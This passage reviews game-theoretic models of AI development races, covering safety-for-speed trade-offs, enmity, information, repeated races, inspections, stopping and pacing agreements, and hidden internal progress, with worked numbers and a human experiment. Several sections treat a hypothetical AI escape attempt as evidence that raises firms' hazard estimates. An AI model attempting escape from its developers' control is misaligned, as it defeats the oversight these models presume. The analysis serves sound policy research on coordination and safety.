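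*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion in three steps. Each row below gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

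The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing alone is no better than joint restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That isn't enough to recommend holding back, because racing still does just as well against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. A side with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. If racing alone were worth 2, holding back would be better for a side that was more than 50% confident that its rival would also hold back. That lower value might be justified, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival.

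Their point that racing can provoke a rival also matters for estimating r. A developer that watches a rival race against it learns how the rival behaves under pressure, but not what the rival would do if the pressure stopped.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Demis Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause when Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and his warning that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. It also quotes the writer Robert Wright, who called this easy to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon.

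Dario Amodei was answering a different question, about slowing down rather than pausing. In a conversation with Hassabis that the World Economic Forum published, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei thought that AI better than humans at everything might be only a year or two away, and said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. But he said slowing down wasn't possible because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he argued, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

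In effect, Amodei was assigning a high r to Hassabis and a low one to China. With several rivals, waiting works only if all of them wait. Suppose a developer puts r at 90% for each of three American competitors and 40% for a Chinese one, and treats their decisions as independent. The chance that all four wait is 29%, below the starting threshold of 62.5%. Without the Chinese competitor, it is 73%. Cutting off the chips is therefore a way to remove the least trusted rival from the calculation. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing down competitors as part of racing, and China could reasonably see it that way too.

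Among American companies, trust may have grown since then. In July, Semafor reported that Hassabis wanted a US standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, with the leading companies slowing down together if major risks came to light. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. The statements were easy to make, and the Associated Press noted that the proposals still depended on the companies working together and, to some extent, on government regulation. But public statements can help companies learn what their rivals believe. Even if two rivals both believe the evidence, they will race if neither knows that the other believes it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helped to establish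 common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

### Rivals that might not wait

A rival may see the same evidence and still prefer to lead. The table shows what four rivals would expect from leading, with the same payoffs except where noted. Each of the first three lowers its estimate of its own chance of deploying safely from 0.7 to 0.5 after news about the technology.

| Rival | Before the news | After the news |
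|---|---|---|
| Has the same values as the developer | −60 | −160 |
| Values the prize at 200 | +10 | −110 |
| Counts a disaster as a loss of only 150 | +15 | −35 |
| Doesn't believe the news, and puts its chance at 0.9 throughout | +40 | +40 |

A rival with a positive figure will race even if it is sure the developer will wait. A rival with a negative figure prefers that both wait, but it will hold back only if it has enough trust that the developer will wait too.

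The argument can therefore still hold against a greedier or less vulnerable rival, because bad enough news can deter that rival too. At a 0.7 chance of safety, a rival races regardless if it values the prize at more than 186. At 0.5, that threshold rises to 420. The loss from a disaster that is just enough to deter the rival falls from 200 to 80 when the chance of safety drops from 0.7 to 0.5, which is below even the developer's original estimate of the rival.

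Disbelief is a more serious problem, because evidence has no effect on a rival that rejects it. The Times of Israel reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI. Roussel and colleagues point to opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly take the danger seriously. That may be true of the public and researchers, but restraint between states depends on what their leaders believe. A developer that wants a sceptical rival to wait has to give it evidence it can check for itself, such as a test the rival can run on its own models.

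Some rivals may believe the evidence, promise to wait and carry on in secret. Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of agreeing to wait, but 40% of rivals that agree would cheat. Then r is 54%, which is too low at the start of the example but high enough after the news about the technology, when the minimum is 33%. If inspections halved the cheating, r would be 72%, which is enough in both cases. Inspections can be less reliable when the technology seems more dangerous, because the minimum r is lower.

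Large data centres are hard to hide, which should help inspectors for now. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make such centres unnecessary, which would weaken an agreement that relies on counting them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. This would make joining easier, since a country could keep the AI it already uses, but the agreement would still need a way to detect cheating.

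Fear of losing can matter more than the hope of winning. In the example, a developer loses nothing if its rival deploys safely, but a state that expects the winner to dominate it would count that outcome as a loss. If it sets that loss at 200, its expected loss from waiting alone is 280 instead of 160, and it will wait only if r is above 79%. After the news about the technology, the minimum is 50%. A credible promise to share the benefits would reduce the fear of losing, so each side would need less trust in the other before it waited.

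Abraham and colleagues also warn that one country may be able to shift more of the risk onto others. A government that thinks it could withstand an accident better than its neighbours has less reason to wait. Root's basic model favours sabotage, but Root finds that including the cumulative dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. However, each government has to see those dangers as its own. An escape attempt by one of its own models might persuade it, even if a report of harm in another country does not.

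## Race models in which teams give up safety for speed

A developer partly chooses its chance of deploying safely, because it can skip precautions to move faster. The examples so far mostly treated that chance as given. Several race models focus on this choice and predict how much safety a self-interested team would give up for speed.

### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that several later papers build on. Each team has a capability, which it can't change during the race, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds advanced AI first. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference,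 because the losers never deploy anything.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the laggard can get almost 0.4 by overtaking, but only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, by letting the leader win. So it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets no more than 0.2 either way and has nothing to gain. The leader can't afford any more safety than that. In general, overtaking pays when

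leader's safety − lead > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

and the leader does best to choose the highest safety at which it doesn't pay:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 60%. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability is 80%. A lead of 0.2 means that the leader's advantage is worth a fifth of the speed a team would lose by going from no precautions to complete safety. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured that advantage for AI.

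Enmity is easier to change than capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If enmity is 1 and the winner gives half the prize to causes that both companies value as much as their own profits, the companies behave as if enmity were 0.5. A company with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If the companies value the donations only 60% as much as their own profits, its safety rises to 0.32 instead. The promise has these effects only if the companies believe that the winner will keep it.

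### What seeing a rival's precautions would add

Teams in this model observe capability but not precautions. Each team works out how much safety the other will choose, so neither learns that its rival is more careless than expected. But we can still use the model's payoffs to work out how a team should respond if it did learn this.

We first need to know what the leader expects. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the laggard's safety as the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the laggard's safety is 0.2. The two teams' scores are then level, and the leader wins so narrowly that it would lose if it added any precautions.

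Now suppose the leader learns that the laggard has cut its safety to 0.1. The laggard is faster than expected, so the leader has to cut its own safety from 0.4 to 0.3 to stay ahead, which raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 70%. Even a leader that has no enmity and cares only about avoiding disaster should make this cut, because the probability would be 90% if the laggard won. This reason to stay ahead resembles the saviour premium, except that acting on it makes the leader less safe.

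The news has the opposite effect on the less capable team. If it learns that the leader's safety is 0.3 instead of 0.4, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.1 to overtake. Winning at that level is worth less than the 0.15 it gets by letting the leader win, so it should stay behind. A less capable team can win only by being even more careless than its rival, so a rival's carelessness gives only the more capable team a good reason to try to win.

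A rival that seems to be ahead may be more capable, or it may have skipped precautions. If it skipped precautions, a careful developer with greater capability could catch up and still be the safer of the two. A developer that wants to use this argument needs to know why its rival is ahead, which it can't learn from the rival's test scores alone.

All this assumes that less careful teams move faster, but a rival can also spend a lot of time on safety and do the work badly. Suppose the leader gives up enough speed for a safety of 0.4 but achieves only 0.1. The laggard could overtake with a safety of almost 0.2, and the probability of disaster would fall from 90% to just over 80%. A leader that does safety work badly is therefore a better reason to race than one that neglects it to go faster, though the two might look much the same from outside.

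### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. The teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everybody's. Each team draws its capability at random from a range that starts at 0. In a wide range, differences in capability matter a lot compared with anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

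| Top of the capability range | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because each team then has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a strong team that knows its rival is close behind.

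Telling teams their rivals' capability as well as their own can help or hurt. It helps when it reveals a large gap, because the laggard gives up and the leader has room to be careful, but it hurts when it reveals a close race. If teams know only their own capability, a risky winner is a weak team whose rival happened to be weak too. When capability varies widely, two weak teams are less common than two closely matched ones, so public information is worse in the bottom two rows, though it is better in the first. The paper's abstract states more simply that information increases the danger.

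More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. When capabilities range up to 1, enmity is 1 and capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 67% to 83%, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is wide, because the winner of a larger field is then less likely to be a weak team that gave up safety for speed.

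In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capability, since no one knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is less true now that anyone can test the leading companies' released models. In this model, the harmful information is about capability, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety practices. But the same document often contains both kinds of information, since a report on a model's dangerous abilities also shows competitors how good the model is.

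### Luck, and rivals that can wait

In the original model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 in score gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original.

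When luck matters a lot, skipping precautions gains a team very little, so less decisive races are usually safer. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capability. In one worked example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology nears completion, and they cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American and British officials believed that extra effort would pay off.

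Their other historical cases fit the model's predictions about information. Sputnik showed the United States that a rival was slightly ahead, and the American satellite programme sped up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and this did not set off a race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because they also differed in many other ways.

Two of their extensions deal with careless rivals. In one, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less takes fewer precautions, and its opponent responds by taking fewer too. In the other, the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each side then gets less protection from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's safety matters, if enmity is 1, neither state knows its own or its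 rival's capability, and winner and loser contribute equally to the danger. The second extension seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because companies can cause accidents during training and testing even if they never win the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait before deploying a technology. Each side's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is worse for both sides than losing the race.

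The option to wait changes how a close race affects safety. In the original model, a smaller lead always makes the leader less safe, unless the lead is big enough for full safety. When the sides can wait, two equal rivals may both be fairly cautious, because each has a good chance of winning later with a safer version. A laggard that is far behind gives up. The dangerous rival is hostile and behind but could still win with its current system. It can't expect to win by waiting, so it deploys despite the risk, and the leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

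A developer that sees a rival skipping precautions should therefore ask how far behind the rival is and how much it fears losing. The model gives some support for helping the rival catch up, or for pulling so far ahead that it quits the race. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and think reducing the enmity between the teams may be better. Their caution seems right, because a rival that was too weak to risk skipping precautions becomes more dangerous as it catches up, and an outsider could easily misjudge how far behind it is.

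They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides use their most powerful version throughout the race if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on waiting or using only weaker versions until one of them has mastered the technology. A safety improvement that cut the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because both sides would start using the powerful version they had been avoiding. The effect disappears when enmity is so high that they would have used that version anyway. This is a reason to be careful about sharing partial safety fixes with a rival that is holding back, but not with one that is already reckless.

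### Repeated races and the chance of being found out

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models what happens when outsiders catch a team cutting corners, which the models above barely cover. The race lasts many rounds. In each round, a team develops either safely, which costs more, or unsafely, which is faster. The teams split a small market every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the risk grows with the share of rounds it played unsafely.

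In the model by Han and colleagues, some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and a third kind start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Han and colleagues assume that players tend to imitate those who do better, and calculate which behaviour spreads.

In a short race the prize is nearly all that matters. Two players who make the same choice split it, but if both are unsafe they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings only if there is no setback. Both do better per round if both are safe when the setback risk for a player that is always unsafe exceeds 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads on its own only when that risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them all to be unsafe. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation in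 this range.

An unsafe player that is found out earns nothing in that round. With the paper's usual numbers, the market is worth 4 per round and safe development costs 1. If nobody is found out, an unsafe player facing a safe one earns 2.4 per round, and the safe one earns 0.6. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the unsafe player averages 1.2 and the safe one 1.8, because the safe player gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught. The two average the same when the chance is 37.5%.

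Whether this changes behaviour depends on the length of the race. In a race of 100 steps, an unsafe player that is never caught earns about 160 from the market, so losing half of that would matter little next to the prize of 10,000. In a race of a million steps, it earns about 1.6 million from the market, and the prize is almost irrelevant. A fairly high chance of exposure is then enough to make unsafe play rare.

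AI companies may disagree about which of these races they are in. A company that expects to sell many generations of models has a lot to lose from a scandal, while one that expects to reach superintelligence in two years may see a scandal as a minor setback. In the short race, exposure would not deter a player even if it ended the player's sales in every later round. The penalty would have to threaten the prize itself, for example by letting a regulator stop the player's training.

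In this model, exposure means that customers see a player's unsafe play. A player that copies its opponent always sees the opponent's last move, whether or not customers do. In long races, the threat of being copied also discourages unsafe play.

Adding competitors makes a short race worse, because it takes only one unsafe player to win the prize. It also matters who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put always-safe and always-unsafe players on networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The network makes little difference if everyone has the same number of neighbours, but unsafe play becomes much less common if a few players have far more connections than the rest. This suggests regulators could achieve a lot by influencing a few central companies, although simulations with a hundred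 or more players may be a poor guide to a race among a handful.

### An experiment with human players

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos have since tested a version of this race with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, analyses the choices of 338 of the 471 participants they recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

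Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback, in which a winner lost all its earnings from the race. The researchers varied only the maximum chance of a setback, which applied to a winner that had chosen the unsafe option in every round. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

| Highest chance of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
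|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would affect how often they chose unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it did play unsafely more often. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

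The opponent's last move mattered more. In the main analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafe next by about 2.4. Someone with a 50% chance of playing unsafely after a safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. A separate analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, found a smaller effect. For a player whose own last move had been safe, the odds rose by about a third, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect that some pairs played unsafely more often than others throughout.

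The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just played safely. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out players' first moves. Among players who had just played unsafely, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do it again.

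The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both need testing again with new players. They also warn that the figures show associations, not the effects of any one move.

A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence about AI companies or states is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An opponent's unsafe move could hurt a player only by reducing their chance of winning, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a rival's carelessness could also endanger them. In the models, a team may hold back because a disaster would hurt it whoever caused it, and the experiment's design would remove that reason for restraint. The players also had no way to talk, make agreements or inspect each other's work. They were individuals playing for a few pounds, whereas a company's decisions pass through boards, lawyers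 and safety staff.

Players in the experiment could see how careful their rivals were, a feature that the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. They tended to respond to carelessness by being careless themselves, even though they could have let a reckless opponent risk losing everything.

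## Race models in which rivals watch, stop and warn each other

A developer's restraint does more good if rivals can see it and respond. In most of the models above, each team chooses how careful to be, and the race continues until one wins. Economists have since modelled companies that can stop for good, slow down for a while, hide their progress or warn outsiders of a danger.

### Stopping when the rival can see it

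In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each improve their own technology until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, then depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. A constant hazard of 0.2 a year, for instance, gives about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. Once both firms stop, the hazard falls to zero, and they can go on selling what they have built.

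Further development raises a firm's future profits but might destroy them all. If its rival has already stopped, the firm should stop too once

growth rate of its profits from further development ≤ hazard

Suppose two equally advanced firms have reached the point where this condition holds. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and want to stop too. Carrying on would only add danger, so in every equilibrium both firms stop by this point. They don't need an agreement, because a firm left racing alone would stop out of self-interest. But competition can still do harm, since a firm without a rival might have stopped earlier.

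In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a growing market and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. With time counted in years, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows continuously at 40% a year. Under the paper's formulas, development ends between 1.9 and 3.5 years from the start. If an escape attempt convinced both firms that the hazard was twice as high at every stage, development would end between 0.9 and 1.7 years from the start. News that the technology is more dangerous therefore shortens this race if both firms believe it.

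### What a delay in the news does

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to a disaster.

They illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. With time in years, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the firm discounts future profits at 10%. The hazard is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If news takes two years on average, the possible outcomes have these values to a firm, as multiples of its current annual profit:

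| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

A firm that is sure its rival will respond does better to stop first, for 3.2, than to race until disaster, for 1.2. With slower news, stopping first is worth less. It becomes worse than racing when the average delay exceeds

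(hazard − gain from own progress + loss from rival's progress) ÷ (discount rate × gain from own progress)

The longest tolerable delay in the example is 15 years. With longer delays, racing until disaster is an equilibrium even though both firms would prefer to stop, but other equilibria exist in which they stop. If the hazard were 0.6, the longest tolerable delay would be only 7 years, so firms can tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous. The delays are long here because the firms are patient and gain so little from racing. Firms that discounted at 30% would tolerate only a third as much delay.

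When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. They may keep developing for a while first, because each would rather stop second. But faster news makes waiting less profitable, so the extra development shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

### Three zones of trust

So far each firm has known that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A rational company could behave like this if it didn't believe in the danger.

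A firm can stop first and hope that its rival responds. This is worth 3.2 if the rival is willing to stop and 0.7 if it isn't, compared with 1.2 from racing. Stopping first is better than racing when trust is above 17%.

The two firms can also stop together at a time they both expect. Stopping is then worth 10 to a firm if its rival is willing to stop and 0.7 if it isn't. But a firm may be tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the rival has stopped. Waiting like this is worth 5.5 if the rival is willing and 1.2 if it isn't, so stopping at the expected time is the better choice when trust is above 9%.

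| Trust | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together or race until disaster, but neither will stop first |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms can still stop together, and there is a limit on the chance that they race forever |

In the top zone, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 24% when trust is 30%, and at most 4% when trust is 50%.

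Even when trust is high in this sense, a firm may expect a disaster. With 20% trust, it may stop while thinking there is an 80% chance that its rival will carry on and cause one. It stops because racing is worth so little that even a small chance of the rival responding is worth more. The thresholds would be higher for a less dangerous technology.

Evidence of carelessness can move the firms from one zone to another. For example, if the hazard is 0.8 and each firm has 20% trust in the other, they can stop together. A report that the rival skips its tests then lowers trust to 12%, because people read it as a sign that the rival will never stop.

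| What the firms believe | Hazard | Trust | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.8 | 20% | 17% | 24% | They may stop together |
| The rival seems less willing to stop | 0.8 | 12% | 17% | 24% | They race until disaster |
| The technology also seems more dangerous | 1 | 12% | 9% | 17% | They may stop together |

In the second row, the report removes every equilibrium in which the firms stop, even though it doesn't make the technology any more dangerous. In the last row, the report also describes an escape attempt, which raises both firms' estimate of the hazard enough to make up for the lost trust.

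The model assumes that the firms distrust each other equally and know it. Even if only the developer loses trust, a rival that knows this can't count on the developer to stop.

Whether the fall from 20% to 12% is justified depends on what the report shows. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger is the same whichever firm is ahead, so a rival's skipped tests matter only as evidence of whether it would be willing to stop. How a company has responded to bad results is better evidence of that than how much it tests. A developer that assumes every careless rival will never stop could therefore cause a race that both sides wanted to avoid.

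### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

With inspections and better monitoring, each firm would learn sooner that the other had stopped. Stopping first would then be more attractive, because the rival would respond sooner. Waiting for confirmation that the rival had stopped would also be more attractive, because a firm that waited would spend less time exposed to danger after the rival stopped. The added appeal of waiting can undermine a plan to stop together.

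The values below are again for a hazard of 1, if trust is about 8%. They are averages over rivals that are willing to stop and rivals that aren't.

| Average delay | Stop together | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, a firm that expects its rival to stop does best to stop at the same time. With a one-year delay, it does better to keep racing until it has confirmation that the rival has stopped. The rival reasons the same way, so neither ever gets confirmation, and both race until disaster. With a six-month delay, stopping first is better than racing forever. Waiting for confirmation becomes better than stopping together when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes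 better than racing forever when it falls to a little under 7 months.

With a six-month delay in news, the model guarantees only that two willing firms have at most a 90% chance of racing forever. Instant news lowers that limit to 30%. If trust is below about 5%, even instant news is not enough.

This result is a warning about slow inspections, but with these figures, faster news does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. When trust is higher, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the point at which waiting for confirmation spoils the plan to stop together. Governments or companies designing an inspection scheme should worry about this mainly when the two sides barely trust each other, and should then try to make the news arrive very quickly.

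### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and speed up again. The paper appeared in September, soon after several heads of AI companies called for pacing, meaning slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

The new feature is a safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI. It advances at a steady rate, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which may grow with the distance. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up. Firms that are pacing advance together at the threshold's speed.

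Suppose the threshold moves at 60% of full speed. As before, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at 50% a year and its rival's lowers them at 25%. For simplicity, let the hazard be the same at every point above the threshold. Two figures determine what happens:

lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (gain from own progress − loss from rival's progress) = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × gain from own progress = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

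| Hazard above the threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.2 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing together adds 0.1 a year to profit growth, so if the hazard is smaller than that, the two firms are jointly better off racing. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival is certain to race. Slowing to the threshold lowers the leader's growth by 0.2 a year, so if the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though the rival won't.

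In the middle range, the firms are in an assurance game. In the paper's example, the leader is exactly on the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. This difference is enough to make racing stable, but it is only about 1.5%, so the leader would lose little by finding out whether its rival would respond.

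#### How an escape attempt enters the model

An escape attempt can raise both firms' estimate of the hazard. If the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.15, pacing becomes possible where only racing was stable before. If it rises to 0.25, racing is no longer stable.

The same attempt might also show that safety work is further behind than anyone thought, which can have the opposite effect. Firms that learn they are above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up soon enough. In the example, with a 30% discount rate, they will wait about one year if the hazard is 0.15 and about two years if it is 0.25. If safety needs three years to catch up, they keep racing, because pausing would mean losing too much growth while still facing the danger.

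*Racing to Ruin* contains a similar warning. Suppose that existing models stay dangerous forever, even after both firms stop. The firms then stop only when

growth rate of profits from further development ≤ yearly rise in the hazard ÷ (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose profits would grow at 30% a year, the discount rate is 10% and the hazard rises by 0.1 a year. If the current hazard is 0.1, the right side is 50%, so the firms stop. If it is 0.4, the right side is 20%, so they keep going. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms in the second case as having "nothing left to lose", since they are likely to be ruined anyway.

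A developer should therefore ask whether an escape attempt shows that the next AI model would be dangerous or that the ones already in use are. Danger from the next model is a good reason to pause, while danger from current models calls for repairing or withdrawing them. Real companies can do this, but the firms in these race models can't undo what they have built.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.15 would make racing unstable. This supports sharing safety research with a rival, as long as the research doesn't also speed up the rival's capabilities. But the model leaves out the source of safety progress, so it can't show whether a firm would pay for it.

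The firms in both papers care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to hold back than these results suggest.

### Progress hidden inside a company

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may not know how advanced a company's best model is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. In their setup, a model becomes visible to rivals, earns profits and creates danger only once it is deployed.

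The lag makes cheating more attractive. Suppose both firms have promised to pace, and one secretly races for a year. By the time the other can respond, the cheater leads by 0.4 years of full-speed progress. The other firm can then race too, but it can't close the gap while both move at the same top speed.

In the example, the longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the hazard:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
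|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None |
| 0.11 | About 8 months |
| 0.12 | About 17 months |
| 0.15 | About 4 years |
| 0.2 or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside them. In this model a shorter lag never hurts, because each firm knows that the other is rational. *Racing to Ruin* shows that faster news could do harm when firms trust each other very little, so an evaluator's effect may depend on how much the firms already trust each other.

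Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary pacing. In Gan's model, each lab decides once what share of its computing power goes to capability research, and keeps to it. At the pace that would be best for the labs as a group, a lab could gain by speeding up, so a pledge to keep that pace would fail. But labs in this model can't punish a cheat by speeding up later, and that threat sustains pacing in the middle range of the September model. Gan's objection is therefore strongest when labs can't detect cheating or can't respond in time.

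Rivals in Gan's model also don't always slow down when one lab does. Each lab keeps something of value if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps, and to speed up if it is worth less.

Gan finds that a more radical openness would work better, with every lab publishing its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own work, so the labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

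### Why the size of a disaster matters here but not in Tan's model

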